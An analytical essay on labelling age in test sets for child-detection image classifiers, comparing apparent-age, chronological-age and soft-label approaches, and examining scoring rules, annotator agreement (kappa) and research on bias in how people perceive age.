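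Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that having only two annotators is a limitation. They argue that the label depends only weakly on personal opinion, because the two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.98. But this figure covers the whole dataset. ICCWD stores a yes/no label for each image but no age estimate, so a tester can't pick out the borderline images and check how well the annotators agreed on them.

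More observers would make the average steadier but would not settle which people to ask. One reasonable approach is to choose observers who resemble the people who will act on the classifier's output, such as a platform's moderators or a police force's investigators. The label then has a clear meaning, but scores from organisations with different observers are no longer strictly comparable, even for the same classifier and pictures.

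### Adults who look young

If a company tests its classifier against apparent age, the false positive rate will not show how many young-looking adults the classifier treats as children, because the test labels those adults as children too. The mistake is still a problem for them, even if most strangers would have made it.

Defenders of apparent age can reply that a flag is a reason to look further and doesn't establish anyone's age. An adult who is wrongly flagged can show an identity document, or a moderator can check the account holder's records. The European exception for actual adults fits this reply, since it allows evidence from outside the image to override appearance.

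The reply holds only if a second step follows the classifier's decision. When Sora refused to animate a photograph because its classifier had flagged the person as a child, the refusal was final unless the user could appeal. In such cases the company should know how many adults it refuses, which it can learn only from chronological ages.

### Minors who look older

A more serious problem with an apparent-age test is that it counts minors who look like adults as adults, so a classifier could miss every one of them and still get a perfect score. Yet even the European Union's directive covers these minors, because it defines a child by actual age.

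Supporters of apparent age argue that a classifier can use only what an image shows, and that labelling images by chronological age will not change this. If nothing in a picture suggests that a person is under 18, someone has to find out in another way, such as from a birth record or by identifying the person. On this view, a classifier is one part of a larger system, and testers should judge it on what it can infer from an image.

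That answer is less convincing when a company publishes a true positive rate as evidence that it protects children, because readers will take "95% of children" to mean people under 18. If the labels record apparent age, the classifier flagged 95% of people who *look* under 18, and the company should say so. The problem does not arise for generated people, who cannot be younger than they look.

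## The case for keeping the spread of judgements

If 20 people look at a picture and 12 of them think the person is under 18, the majority label is "child", the same as if all 20 had agreed. Supporters of a third view would record the 12-to-8 split instead. They argue that when careful observers disagree about a borderline image, their disagreement is information about the image. Without it, a tester cannot distinguish a classifier's clear mistakes from its answers on images that people can't agree on either.

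### Disagreement as information

The idea comes largely from research on language. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. The workers agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that only hints that antibiotics treat it, by saying that people used DDT against typhus when antibiotics were scarce. Their disagreement showed which sentence was vague. Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed instructions reduced disagreement without improving the labels, because the instructions pushed workers into choices the workers might not believe were right.

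ICCWD's "more likely than not" rule has a similar effect, because an annotator who is 51% sure that a person is a child and one who is 99% sure both have to answer "Child".

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term *human label variation* for plausible differences between annotators, not for errors such as slips of attention. If an annotator overlooks a child in the background, the tester should correct the label. But if two annotators look carefully and still disagree about someone's age, Plank would keep both answers. Plank also urges dataset builders to release each annotator's labels. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

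Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) go further in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, arguing that when a question is truly ambiguous, the distribution of answers "is the ground truth, not a noisy signal to be resolved". This is more convincing for politeness, one of the tasks they studied, than for age. Whether a remark is polite may depend only on how people take it, but a real person has a birth date regardless of how old people judge them to be. For photographs of real people, it is easier to defend the weaker claim that the spread of judgements shows how much the picture reveals. The stronger claim may hold for generated people, who have no birth date.

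### Storing the share of votes

The simplest method is to store *h*, the share of observers who say "under 18". Researchers call this a *soft label* and call a single yes or no a *hard label*. For the picture with 12 votes out of 20, *h* is 0.6.

A tester can use soft labels even if the classifier answers only yes or no. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, divides each item between the two classes. In child detection, a flagged image with *h* = 0.6 would add 0.6 to the true positives and 0.4 to the false positives. If four images have *h* values of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and a classifier flags the first two, majority labels give it a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. Soft labels give it rates of 80% and 20%, even though no other set of yes/no answers would match the observers more closely.

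Small panels need a correction, because three votes out of three don't show that everybody would agree. For *k* "under 18" votes from *N* observers, the same study replaces *k*/*N* with (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Three out of three then gives 0.8, and 20 out of 20 gives 0.95.

### Scoring a probability against a 60/40 split

Many classifiers give a probability, *p*, that the image shows a child. A tester can compare *p* with the votes using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse on average.

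Squared error is one such rule. The penalty is (1 − *p*)² for each observer who says "under 18" and *p*² for each who doesn't. With a 60/40 split, the average penalty is

0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*² = (*p* − 0.6)² + 0.24

The 0.24 comes from the observers' disagreement, and no classifier can avoid it. The rest is zero only when *p* is 0.6. Another strictly proper rule uses logarithms, with an average penalty of −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*). Lower scores are better in every column:

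| Classifier's probability | Squared error, majority label "child" | Squared error, averaged over observers | Logarithmic penalty, averaged over observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.39 | 1.85 |

The classifier that gives a probability of 99% scores better against the majority label, but the one that gives 60% scores better against the votes. Both would flag the image at a cut-off of 0.5, so the true positive rate would not distinguish them. The logarithmic rule penalises overconfidence more heavily, and its penalty has no upper limit as *p* approaches 1.

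Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measures squared error summed over all classes, excluding the unavoidable part. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 annotators per item, a model trained on vote shares had an error of 0.079, compared with 0.118 for one trained on majority votes. Singh and colleagues found a similar advantage on three datasets, including 1,103 pictures of animals and vehicles with about 50 labels each. On those pictures, the two training methods gave nearly the same accuracy (78.1% and 78.5%), so most of the gain was in how well the models' confidence matched the votes. Neither study tested age.

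### Scoring against all the guesses

Observers can also guess an age instead of answering yes or no. In 2015 the competition organiser ChaLearn challenged research teams to predict the apparent age of people in 4,699 photographs, each with guesses from at least 10 people. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, in *DEX*, give the error formula:

error = 1 − exp(−(*x* − *m*)² / (2*s*²))

Here *x* is the program's prediction, *m* is the mean of the guesses and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. The error runs from 0 to 1. Suppose *m* is 17 and the program predicts 20. If *s* is 3, the error is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 0.39. If *s* is 1.5, it is 1 − exp(−2), or 0.86.

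The formula gives a larger error for missing the average when observers agree than when they don't. It does not include the cut-off at 18. With a mean of 17, predictions of 14 and 20 get the same error, although only the second classifies a child as an adult. The formula also barely distinguishes large misses from very large ones. With the same mean and an *s* of 1.5, a prediction of 22 already has an error above 0.99.

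DEX won the competition with an average error of 0.265, compared with 0.34 for the organisers' human reference. These figures are weak evidence about borderline images, because the collection covered ages 20 to 40 best. For the 2016 edition, *Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (Mallı, Aygün and Ekenel, 2016) reports an average *s* of 4.0 years, with wider disagreement about older faces.

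The formula also doesn't account for observers splitting into two camps. The earlier guesses of 16, 17, 17, 24 and 31 have an average of 21 and an *s* of 5.8. A program that predicts 21 has an error of zero, although nobody guessed an age between 18 and 23, while one that predicts 17, as two observers did, has an error of 0.21.

The *Wasserstein distance* uses every guess, measuring how far the guesses would have to move, on average, to match the prediction. For these five people the distance is 5.2 years from a prediction of 21 and 4.4 years from a prediction of 17, so the ranking reverses. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a competition in predicting annotators' disagreements, adopted this measure for answers on an ordered scale.

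### An "undecidable" label

A dataset can also have a label for people whose age observers cannot judge. In MIAP, a collection of pictures of people, annotators could label perceived age as young, middle, older or unknown, according to *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021).

Professional image assessors have the same difficulty. One IWF analyst says that younger children are obvious, "but how can you tell if someone is 17 or 18?" Medical training may not help. *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021) describes a study in which doctors did no better than lay people at judging from photographs whether adult women were over 18. According to IWF's *Ages of Children Identified*, a government image database helps IWF analysts confirm the ages of older victims. "Undecidable"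 should therefore mean undecidable from the picture, because records elsewhere may still establish the person's age.

Testers should report how often a classifier flags undecidable images, separately from the other results. Kireev and colleagues, for example, left the 63 "Disagreement" images out of their tests. If all 63 people were children, the best method's true positive rate would be between 72.6% and 76.2%, instead of 75.3%, depending on how many of them it flagged.

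However, two annotators will miss many such images. If 60% of all observers would say "under 18", two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so about half of these images would get an ordinary label. More annotators would help, but the tester still has to decide how much disagreement makes an image undecidable. Setting the limits at 25% and 75% of votes, for example, replaces one sharp boundary with two.

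### Rules that demand a yes or no

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that majority labels hide too much, but it also objects to soft labels because a platform must either remove a picture or leave it up. If observers split 60/40 on an image, a model that reproduces that split exactly gets a perfect score, yet at least 40% of observers will disagree with whatever the platform does.

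They instead compare each decision with each annotator's own stable opinion. To separate these opinions from slips, they estimate how often annotators contradict themselves when they see the same question twice. For a classifier of toxic comments, the method reduced a score of 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for recognising objects barely changed. Detecting children is probably similar to recognising objects when the child is a toddler, and to judging toxicity when the person is 17.

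Supporters of soft labels can answer that a decision requires a threshold but not a hard label. A platform that sends flagged pictures to a moderator might want to catch every image that at least 30% of observers think shows a child. A platform that closes accounts automatically might require 80%. The same stored votes can test both policies, whereas a majority label fixes the threshold at 50%. Some protective laws also provide explicitly for doubt, by presuming that a person of uncertain age is a child.

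The choice of observers can be just as explicit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a developer decide what kinds of people sit on a "jury". The system predicts how individual annotators would judge a new item, draws many juries from them and combines the results into one outcome.

### Why a vote share is not a probability

If 60% of observers say "under 18", the chance that the person is under 18 may not be 60%. Suppose 20 people look at a picture and each privately puts the chance at 55%. If they have to answer yes or no, all 20 say "under 18", so the share is 100% even though everyone was unsure.

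Spread can also make a clear image look ambiguous when observers are careless. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) points out that the spread of guesses in APPA-REAL combines the ambiguity of the image with the voters' own uncertainty in reading it.

One remedy is to ask each observer for a probability, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) lists as a way of obtaining soft labels. In the example, the average answer would be 55%. Another remedy is to collect votes on faces whose ages are on record and find what percentage of the people with a 60% vote share were under 18. If 45% were, the tester can treat a 60% share as a 45% probability. But this conversion depends on the mix of ages, so the same vote share would mean a higher probability in a set of school photographs than in pictures of university students.

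### The cost of many votes

The share of observers who judge someone to be under 18 is unreliable when it comes from only a few votes. If 60% of all observers would say "under 18", a random panel of five has a 32% chance of a majority voting "not a child".

Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers settled at 15 to 20 workers per sentence. In Kohli's experiments, a model needed about 10 annotators to learn the overall split, but 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagreed about most. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 annotators when measuring how polarised opinions are. A test that compares two models can need more raters when it has to allow for each rater's habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), allowing for these habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and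 from 9 to 20 on another.

At 20 judgements per image, ICCWD would have needed 200,000 judgements instead of 20,000. Most of the extra ones would go to pictures of toddlers and pensioners, about whom observers rarely disagree. A tester could instead ask two annotators to estimate the age in each image, and collect 18 more judgements only if either estimate falls between 15 and 21. If a tenth of the images needed the extra judgements, the total would be 38,000.

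Another option is to test on fewer pictures and collect more judgements of each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of judgements, using as many as 100 per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. The drawback is that the test covers a narrower range of pictures.

Adding annotators helps measure disagreement but doesn't necessarily resolve it. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which the proportion of dissenting answers usually stayed the same as more annotators joined.

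### Errors that all observers share

Target bias, the error in the average guess, does not show up as disagreement. If all 20 observers take a 17-year-old for about 25, they all vote "not a child" and the image appears easy. The ChaLearn formula penalises a given distance from the average guess more heavily when the guesses are closer together, even if they are wrong. If the guesses have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a program that predicts the true age of 17 gets an error of almost exactly 1, the worst possible score.

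Such errors may often run in the same direction. BSR, a consultancy on corporate responsibility, warns that companies probably undercount abuse material because reviewers and programs mistake some adolescents for adults. Instructions can also bias labels. According to *Data Cards* (2022), MIAP's annotators had to choose the older of two age categories when in doubt. Annotators who follow that rule will agree more often, but their labels will all be biased towards the older category.

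Other ways of combining guesses share this fault, but the spread is easier to misread because a unanimous vote looks like certainty. Recording annotators' backgrounds, as Plank advises, would let a tester check whether some groups guess older ages than others. The tester would still need birth dates to find an error that every group shares.

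## How often the two ages fall on different sides of 18

To measure how often the choice of label matters, researchers need age guesses for people whose real ages are on record. Results so far suggest that apparent and chronological age seldom fall on different sides of 18 for toddlers or 40-year-olds. They often do for people aged 15 to 17, because observers tend to think teenagers are older than they are.

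### The guesses in APPA-REAL

APPA-REAL records both apparent and chronological age. According to ChaLearn's download page, *APPA-REAL DATABASE*, it has 7,591 images and about 250,000 guesses, with around 38 per image. The guesses came from players of a Facebook game, users of the website AgeGuess and paid online workers. ChaLearn and Clapés and colleagues both give a standard error of 0.3 years.

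That figure looks too low. If single guesses about a face have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *N* guesses has a standard error of

*s* ÷ √*N*

A standard error of 0.3 with 38 guesses implies that the guesses have a standard deviation *s* of 0.3 × √38, or about 1.8 years. Only about 3% of guesses would differ from the average by more than four years.

Other figures for the same votes show more scatter. The average *s* of 4.0 years that Mallı and colleagues reported comes from about 8,000 faces in the same collection. With 38 guesses per face, this gives a standard error of 0.65 years, about twice the stated figure. (The number of guesses doesn't quite add up either, since 250,000 divided by 7,591 is 33, but this makes little difference.)

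Experiments with other faces also point to a larger spread. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* (Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues, 2026) measured how far single guesses lie from the average guess for the same face. In two experiments with pictures of adults, the mean distance was 4.7 and 5.4 years, but it was smaller for young faces. Straight lines fitted to the results give about 3.5 and 4.7 years at age 20, although a curve fits better and would lower both figures. An *s* of 1.8 years corresponds to a mean distance of only about 1.5 years.

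Deleting extreme guesses would not explain the difference. In the thesis *Automatic Real and Apparent Age Estimation in Still Images* (2015), which covers the forerunner of APPA-REAL, Pardo García removed guesses more than 10 years from the median. The AgeGuess team removes guesses more than two standard deviations from the mean (Barthold Jones, Nash and colleagues, 2019, *The AgeGuess database, an open online resource on chronological and perceived ages*). If guesses follow a normal distribution, the AgeGuess rule would reduce an *s* of 4.0 years only to about 3.5. ChaLearn publishes every guess and the standard deviation for each image, so users can calculate the standard error directly.

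The correction matters for faces whose average guessed age is close to 18. Suppose the whole population of observers would, on average, guess that a person is 17.5. If the standard error is 0.3 years, a panel of 38 has a 5% chance of averaging 18 or more, which would give the person the wrong apparent-age label. If the standard error is 0.65 years, the chance is 22%.

### A stable average can still be wrong

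A small standard error doesn't rule out a large target bias. If observers overestimate a face by *b* years on average, the typical error of a panel's average (the root mean square) is

√(*b*² + *s*² ÷ *N*)

With *b* = 5 and *s* = 4, one person's guess has a typical error of 6.4 years. Averaging 38 guesses reduces this to 5.0 years, and adding more guesses cannot reduce it below 5.0.

Clapés and colleagues report that apparent and real age in APPA-REAL differ by an average of 5.98 years, in either direction. This is 20 times the stated standard error. Their best correction of the guesses for differences between male and female observers only reduced the gap to 5.66 years.

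Training the observers may not help much either. Barthold Jones and colleagues describe ten students who spent several weeks reading research on how people judge age, hoping to beat the other users of AgeGuess, but did no better. The result is unpublished and the group was small, but it fits the idea that much of the error comes from the faces.

### Why teenagers look older than they are

Clapés and colleagues plotted the average apparent age of people at each real age. Observers overestimated the ages of people from 10 to about 30 and underestimated the ages of older people. (Another passage puts the change from overestimating to underestimating at 25, which is still well above 18.) The overestimate was about five years for girls aged 13 to 18 and smaller for boys, although for males it continued until age 35.

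Taken literally, these figures mean that the average girl in APPA-REAL looks like an adult from the age of 13. They may be unreliable, because it is unclear how many teenagers they are based on, and the collection's forerunner had very few people under 15. Still, Pardo García found the same pattern in that earlier collection, where observers overestimated the ages of people up to 25.

Newer studies also find that people overestimate the ages of young people, but by different amounts. Ganel and colleagues put the overestimate for young adults at about four years. Davis and Attard-Johnson (2022), in *Your ID, please?*, asked 68 observers to guess the ages of 22 women between 18 and 21. The observers overestimated by about two years on average when they saw plain portraits.

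Over all the photographs, 53 of the 68 observers in that experiment guessed more than a year too high on average, seven guessed more than a year too low, and eight came within a year. The most extreme observer was 15 years too high. Some photographs showed the women in makeup or facemasks, so errors for plain portraits are probably smaller. Even so, a single annotator could easily be someone who guesses far too high.

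It is also uncertain whether observers overestimate girls' ages more than boys'. Ganel and colleagues cite earlier research that found a smaller bias for female faces than for male ones. The five-year figure may therefore be partly due to the particular photographs in APPA-REAL.

One possible explanation is that people who are unsure of an age move their guess towards the average age of the faces they expect to see. This would raise guesses about the young and lower guesses about the old, which is the pattern Ganel and colleagues describe. If they are right, apparent age depends partly on the other pictures in the set. A teenager's photograph might get a higher average guess among pictures of people aged 0 to 95, as in APPA-REAL, than among pictures of other teenagers. APPA-REAL's figure of five years may therefore not hold for a different collection.

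Apparent age may also depend on the observers' own ages. *Contextual and own-age effects in age perception* also says that people commonly overestimate teenagers' ages, and it notes that people are usually best at judging faces from their own age group. So a panel of university students and a panel of retired people may give the same 17-year-old different apparent ages.

### Training on apparent ages to predict real ones

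Although apparent ages are biased, they can be useful for training. Clapés and colleagues trained the same simple neural network once on real ages and once on apparent ages, then scored both versions against real ages. The average error was 14.57 years after training on real ages and 13.58 years after training on apparent ages.

One proposed explanation is that people who look alike have similar apparent ages, even when their real ages are far apart. A network trained on apparent ages is therefore given fewer nearly identical faces with very different labels. It learns a more consistent relation between faces and ages, which outweighs the bias in the labels.

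Both errors are very large, because the network was basic and learned from only a few thousand pictures. Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019), in *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, repeated the comparison with a stronger network. Training on apparent ages reduced the error from 10.4 to 9.2 years. When they added layers to the network, the errors were 7.9 years with real ages and 7.5 with apparent ages. The advantage was smaller for the more accurate network, and it might be smaller still for a good modern one. These averages cover all ages, so they don't show whether the method helps at 18.

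Developers can also correct a bias once they know its size. Clapés and colleagues adjusted each prediction by the average gap between apparent and real age, which lowered the error from 13.58 to 12.07 years. Separate corrections for males and females lowered it to 11.91. The original paper on the collection, *Apparent and real age estimation in still images with deep residual regressors*, describes a similar method that first estimates apparent age and then predicts the difference between that estimate and real age.

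These results support using apparent ages as training labels but not as ground truth in a test, because the researchers needed chronological ages to discover that the predictions had improved. A developer can train a classifier on apparent ages and still test it on chronological ones.

### The chance that a 16-year-old looks 18

The share of people whose apparent age falls on the wrong side of 18 depends on both the average bias and how much apparent age varies among people of the same age. Suppose that the apparent ages of 16-year-olds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years. If observers have no average bias, the mean apparent age is 16, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation below 18, so about 25% of 16-year-olds look 18 or older. If observers overestimate age by two years on average, the mean is 18 and the share is 50%. If they overestimate by five years,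 the share is 84%.

In general, the chance that someone of chronological age *c* has an apparent age of 18 or more is

1 − Φ((18 − *c* − *b*) ÷ 3)

Here *b* is the bias, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above the mean. The next table applies the formula to people who are exactly the stated age.

| Chronological age | Disagreement between the labels | No bias | Bias of +2 years | Bias of +5 years |
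|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Looks 18 or older | 9% | 25% | 63% |
| 15 | Looks 18 or older | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| 16 | Looks 18 or older | 25% | 50% | 84% |
| 17 | Looks 18 or older | 37% | 63% | 91% |
| 19 | Looks under 18 | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| 20 | Looks under 18 | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 21 | Looks under 18 | 16% | 5% | Under 1% |

In a test set with equal numbers of people aged 15, 16, 17, 19, 20 and 21, the two labels differ for 26% of people when there is no bias. Half of these are children who look like adults, and half are adults who look like children. The total rises to 30% with a bias of +2 years and 42% with a bias of +5 years. At +5, the apparent-age label is "not a child" for 83% of the children but "child" for only about 1% of the adults, so nearly all of the differences involve children.

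Such cases are easy to overlook in a test set that covers all ages. If people of these six ages make up a tenth of the images, they add disagreements on only about 3% to 4% of all labels.

The three-year spread is an assumption, and published findings on the real spread conflict. Clapés and colleagues found that apparent age varied less for people between 8 and 25 than for older people, while Pardo García found the most variation between 18 and 30. With a bias of +2 years, a 16-year-old has a 50% chance of an apparent age of 18 or older, whatever the spread. With a bias of +5, the chance is 93% if the spread is two years and 77% if it is four.

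### Asking people who is under 18

In *Different facets of age perception in people with developmental prosopagnosia and “super-recognisers”*, Attard-Johnson, Dark and colleagues (2024) showed 113 people 32 faces and asked whether each person pictured was under or over 18. The people pictured were between 14 and 21, and half were under 18. The researchers left out 18-year-olds, which probably made the task easier.

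The 113 observers were right about 79% of the time, so roughly one judgement in five put a person on the wrong side of 18. Random guessing would have given 50%. The 49 observers with ordinary face-recognition ability averaged 77.7%, the 31 with lifelong difficulty recognising faces averaged 78.6%, and the 33 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at it, averaged 82.7%.

These are individual judgements rather than apparent ages, but they help check the assumptions in the table. If the faces were distributed evenly over the ages in each half of the set, a three-year spread would give 24% wrong answers with no bias, 27% with a bias of +2 years and 40% with +5 years. The observed 21% fits a small bias much better than a five-year one.

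The form of the question may partly explain this. In another task, the same observers guessed adults' ages in years and overestimated people in their twenties, thirties and forties by about four to five years. Someone who would guess 21 for a 17-year-old might still answer "under 18" when asked to choose. An average of guessed ages and a majority of yes/no answers can therefore produce different labels for the same picture, even with the same observers.

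Super-recognisers' five-percentage-point advantage is less certain than the overall accuracy because the test, with only 32 faces, was not very consistent in separating skilled observers from unskilled ones. Its reliability was 0.39, where 1 is perfect.

Forensic researchers had found smaller errors ten years earlier. *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases* (2014) was a pilot study in which experts, non-experts and a computer program estimated the ages of 50 females from frontal photographs of their faces. The females were aged 10 to 19 and came from Germany, Italy and Lithuania. On average, the experts' estimates were off by 1.63 years and the program's by 1.47. The study concluded that visual estimates are reasonably accurate up to the age of 18.

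The experts cannot have shared the five-year bias found in APPA-REAL, because an average overestimate cannot exceed the average error, which limits theirs to 1.63 years. But the narrow range of ages may have made the task easier. As Barthold Jones and colleagues point out, raters can notice that everyone they see is from a limited age group, and their guesses then vary less. Small sets of faces can also give misleading results. *Asymmetric contextual effects in age perception* notes that early studies with few test faces reported errors of three to four years, while later studies with more faces and a broader range of observers reported six to eight.

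Errors as small as those in the pilot would still matter near the cut-off. If the experts' errors followed a normal distribution with no overall bias, an average error of 1.63 years would correspond to a standard deviation of about two years. An expert would then judge a 16-year-old to be 18 or older about 16% of the time, and a 17-year-old about 31% of the time. NIST's programs showed a similar pattern, missing more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds.

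### When experts judge adults who look young

Courts sometimes ask doctors to judge from a picture whether somebody is under 18. In *Age estimation based on pictures and videos*, Rosenbloom (2015) objected to a set of recommendations for such assessments, arguing that no data supported their validity. In an earlier experiment, Rosenbloom had shown pictures of ten adult women to 16 paediatric endocrinologists, who specialise in children's growth and development. The pictures came from legal adult websites that promote a youthful look. The doctors judged the women to be under 18 in 69% of the 160 assessments.

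The experiment shows that even specialists can mistake adults for minors most of the time when the adults look young enough. The doctors answered "under 18" in 69% of the 160 judgements, or about 110, so a majority of them must have given that answer for at least four of the ten women. (If only three women had majorities, there could be at most 3 × 16 + 7 × 8, or 104, such answers.) Apparent-age labels based on these doctors' majority votes would therefore put at least four adult women under 18.

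Rosenbloom chose the women for looking young, so the 69% does not measure how often adults in general look under 18. The same method could give 69% whether one adult woman in 50 looks as young as these ten or one in five does. To measure how common the error is, a researcher would have to select adults without regard to how old they look.

The set also contained no minors, so it cannot show how often the doctors would recognise a real 16-year-old. A doctor who answered "under 18" to every picture would be wrong about all ten women but right about every minor in another set. The 160 judgements concern only ten women, and a different ten might have given a noticeably different percentage.

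Other forensic researchers share Rosenbloom's doubts. *Towards a method for determining age ranges from faces of juveniles* (Cummaudo, Guerzoni and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2009 study by Cattaneo and colleagues as part of the evidence that visual criteria are inadequate once puberty has begun. The 2014 team, which included Cattaneo, looked for a more objective method based on facial measurements from photographs of 1,924 people aged 3 to 24.

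Several of these measurements, each a ratio of two distances, changed steadily with age over the whole range but hardly differed around 18. For males, one ratio averaged 0.560 at ages 15 to 17 and 0.568 at ages 18 to 20, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in each group. If the values are normally distributed, the best rule using that ratio alone would correctly classify about 54% of an equal mix of the two groups, compared with 50% by chance. A whole face contains more information than one ratio, but Cummaudo and colleagues found large overlaps between age groups on every measurement and did not consider the method ready for estimating age.

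In a published reply, the experts who had written the recommendations partly agreed with Rosenbloom. They repeated their warning that estimating age from pictures alone is difficult and sometimes impossible. But they argued that a rough estimate can help a court if the expert explains its limitations, and that some people are clearly below or above the age limit. Rosenbloom had also accepted that some cases are clear, giving children before puberty as an example.

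## Whether annotators agree near 18

Rosenbloom and the experts who replied all accepted that some people are clearly under or over 18. For everyone else, two people labelling the same picture may well disagree, and two measurements of agreement seem to conflict. Kireev and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.98 for ICCWD and conclude that the labelling task is "well defined". *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) reports only 0.39 to 0.73 for pairs of coders in a UK police study. The results probably differ because the researchers measured agreement at different stages, on different mixes of images and on different questions.

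### How kappa works

Kappa compares how often two labellers agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people label 100 pictures, and each answers "child" for 10 of them. Even if they choose their 10 at random, they will agree on about 82 pictures, because both answer "not a child" most of the time. A tester could therefore learn nothing about the labellers' judgement from 82% agreement.

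With *A* for the observed agreement and *E* for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

Kappa is 1 if the labellers always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

In ICCWD, the two annotators ended up agreeing on 9,937 of 10,000 images, so *A* is 0.9937. They agreed on "Child" for 1,675 images and disagreed about 63. If each annotator answered "Child" for half of the 63, each gave that answer for about 17.1% of all images. Chance agreement is then

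*E* = 0.171² + 0.829² = 0.717

and kappa is (0.9937 − 0.717) ÷ (1 − 0.717), or 0.978. A different split of the 63 would barely change the result.

### Agreement after discussion

The 63 disagreements are those that remained after the annotators' discussions. Kireev and colleagues do not say at which stage they calculated kappa, but these final counts give almost exactly the published value of 0.98, so it appears to measure agreement after discussion.

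Kireev and colleagues' statement that discussion resolved "nearly all disagreements" also supports the inference. With ICCWD's mix of labels, kappa rounds to 0.98 only if there are between about 43 and 70 disagreements. If the 0.98 described the labels before discussion, the annotators would have started with at most 70 disagreements and settled only about seven of them. Resolving 90%, for example, would mean they started with 630, which would give a kappa of about 0.78.

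The paper gives no counts from before the discussion. Its dataset description lists one label per image and no separate answers from the two annotators. C4DT's *ICCWD*, a catalogue entry for the project's code repository, describes scripts for downloading the images and scoring detectors but mentions no annotation counts.

Resolving disagreements can greatly change the level of agreement. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), medical experts initially agreed on 326 of 500 answers about patients' records, or 65%. Adjudication settled another 143, so 94% had an accepted answer. The study calculates kappa from the answers before adjudication.

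*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring data quality in medical AI, lists independent observations as a requirement for kappa. Once two annotators have discussed an image, their answers are no longer independent. Even their first answers to the last 9,000 ICCWD images came after they had discussed the first 1,000, which gave them a chance to align their standards. Discussion is a sensible way to produce consistent labels, but a third person who had only the written rules might agree with the two annotators less often.

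### Easy images and borderline images

A kappa calculated before discussion would still be a poor measure of agreement on people near 18 if most of the images were easy. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 ICCWD images (an invented number) were borderline and all 63 disagreements were among them. The annotators would have agreed on all of the other 9,700 images but on only 237 of the 300, or 79%. If each answered "Child" for half of the borderline images, chance agreement on them would be 50% and kappa would be 0.58.

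The next table repeats the calculation for other invented numbers of borderline images, again with balanced labels and all 63 disagreements among them.

| Borderline images | Agreement on them | Kappa on them | Kappa on all 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 79% | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 600 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The published kappa is consistent with every row, so readers cannot tell from it whether the annotators agreed well or hardly better than chance on borderline images. These figures also measure agreement after discussion, and the annotators' first answers would have matched less often.

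Kappa also depends on how evenly the answers divide between "child" and "not a child". If the annotators had answered "child" for 80% of the 300 images instead of half, but still agreed on 79%, chance agreement would rise to 68% and kappa would fall to 0.34. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows this effect with two examiners who agreed about 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes", and 0.77 after the researchers rearranged the data to give 27 "yes" and 26 "no" agreements.

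Kappa may therefore be low because the set of images is lopsided, or high because the images are easy. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, treats agreement as an indicator that depends on the task and the data rather than an absolute measure of label quality. Kireev and colleagues conclude that the task is well defined, which may be true for most of their images, but the kappa doesn't establish it for teenagers.

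*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) reports independent age labels for pictures from Google's Conceptual Captions, which is also the source of ICCWD's pictures. Three online workers chose an age band for each person from a picture cropped to that person. All three chose the same band for only 48.8% of people, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.44. The same workers reached 0.89 when they labelled gender, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower agreement on age.

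The 0.44 is not directly comparable with ICCWD's 0.98. The workers chose among five age bands, so judging the same person to be 28 and 31 counted as a disagreement. One band spans 18, running from 15 to 29, so two workers who judged a person to be 16 and 20 would have agreed. The result still shows that people who label ordinary web photographs independently can disagree about age quite often.

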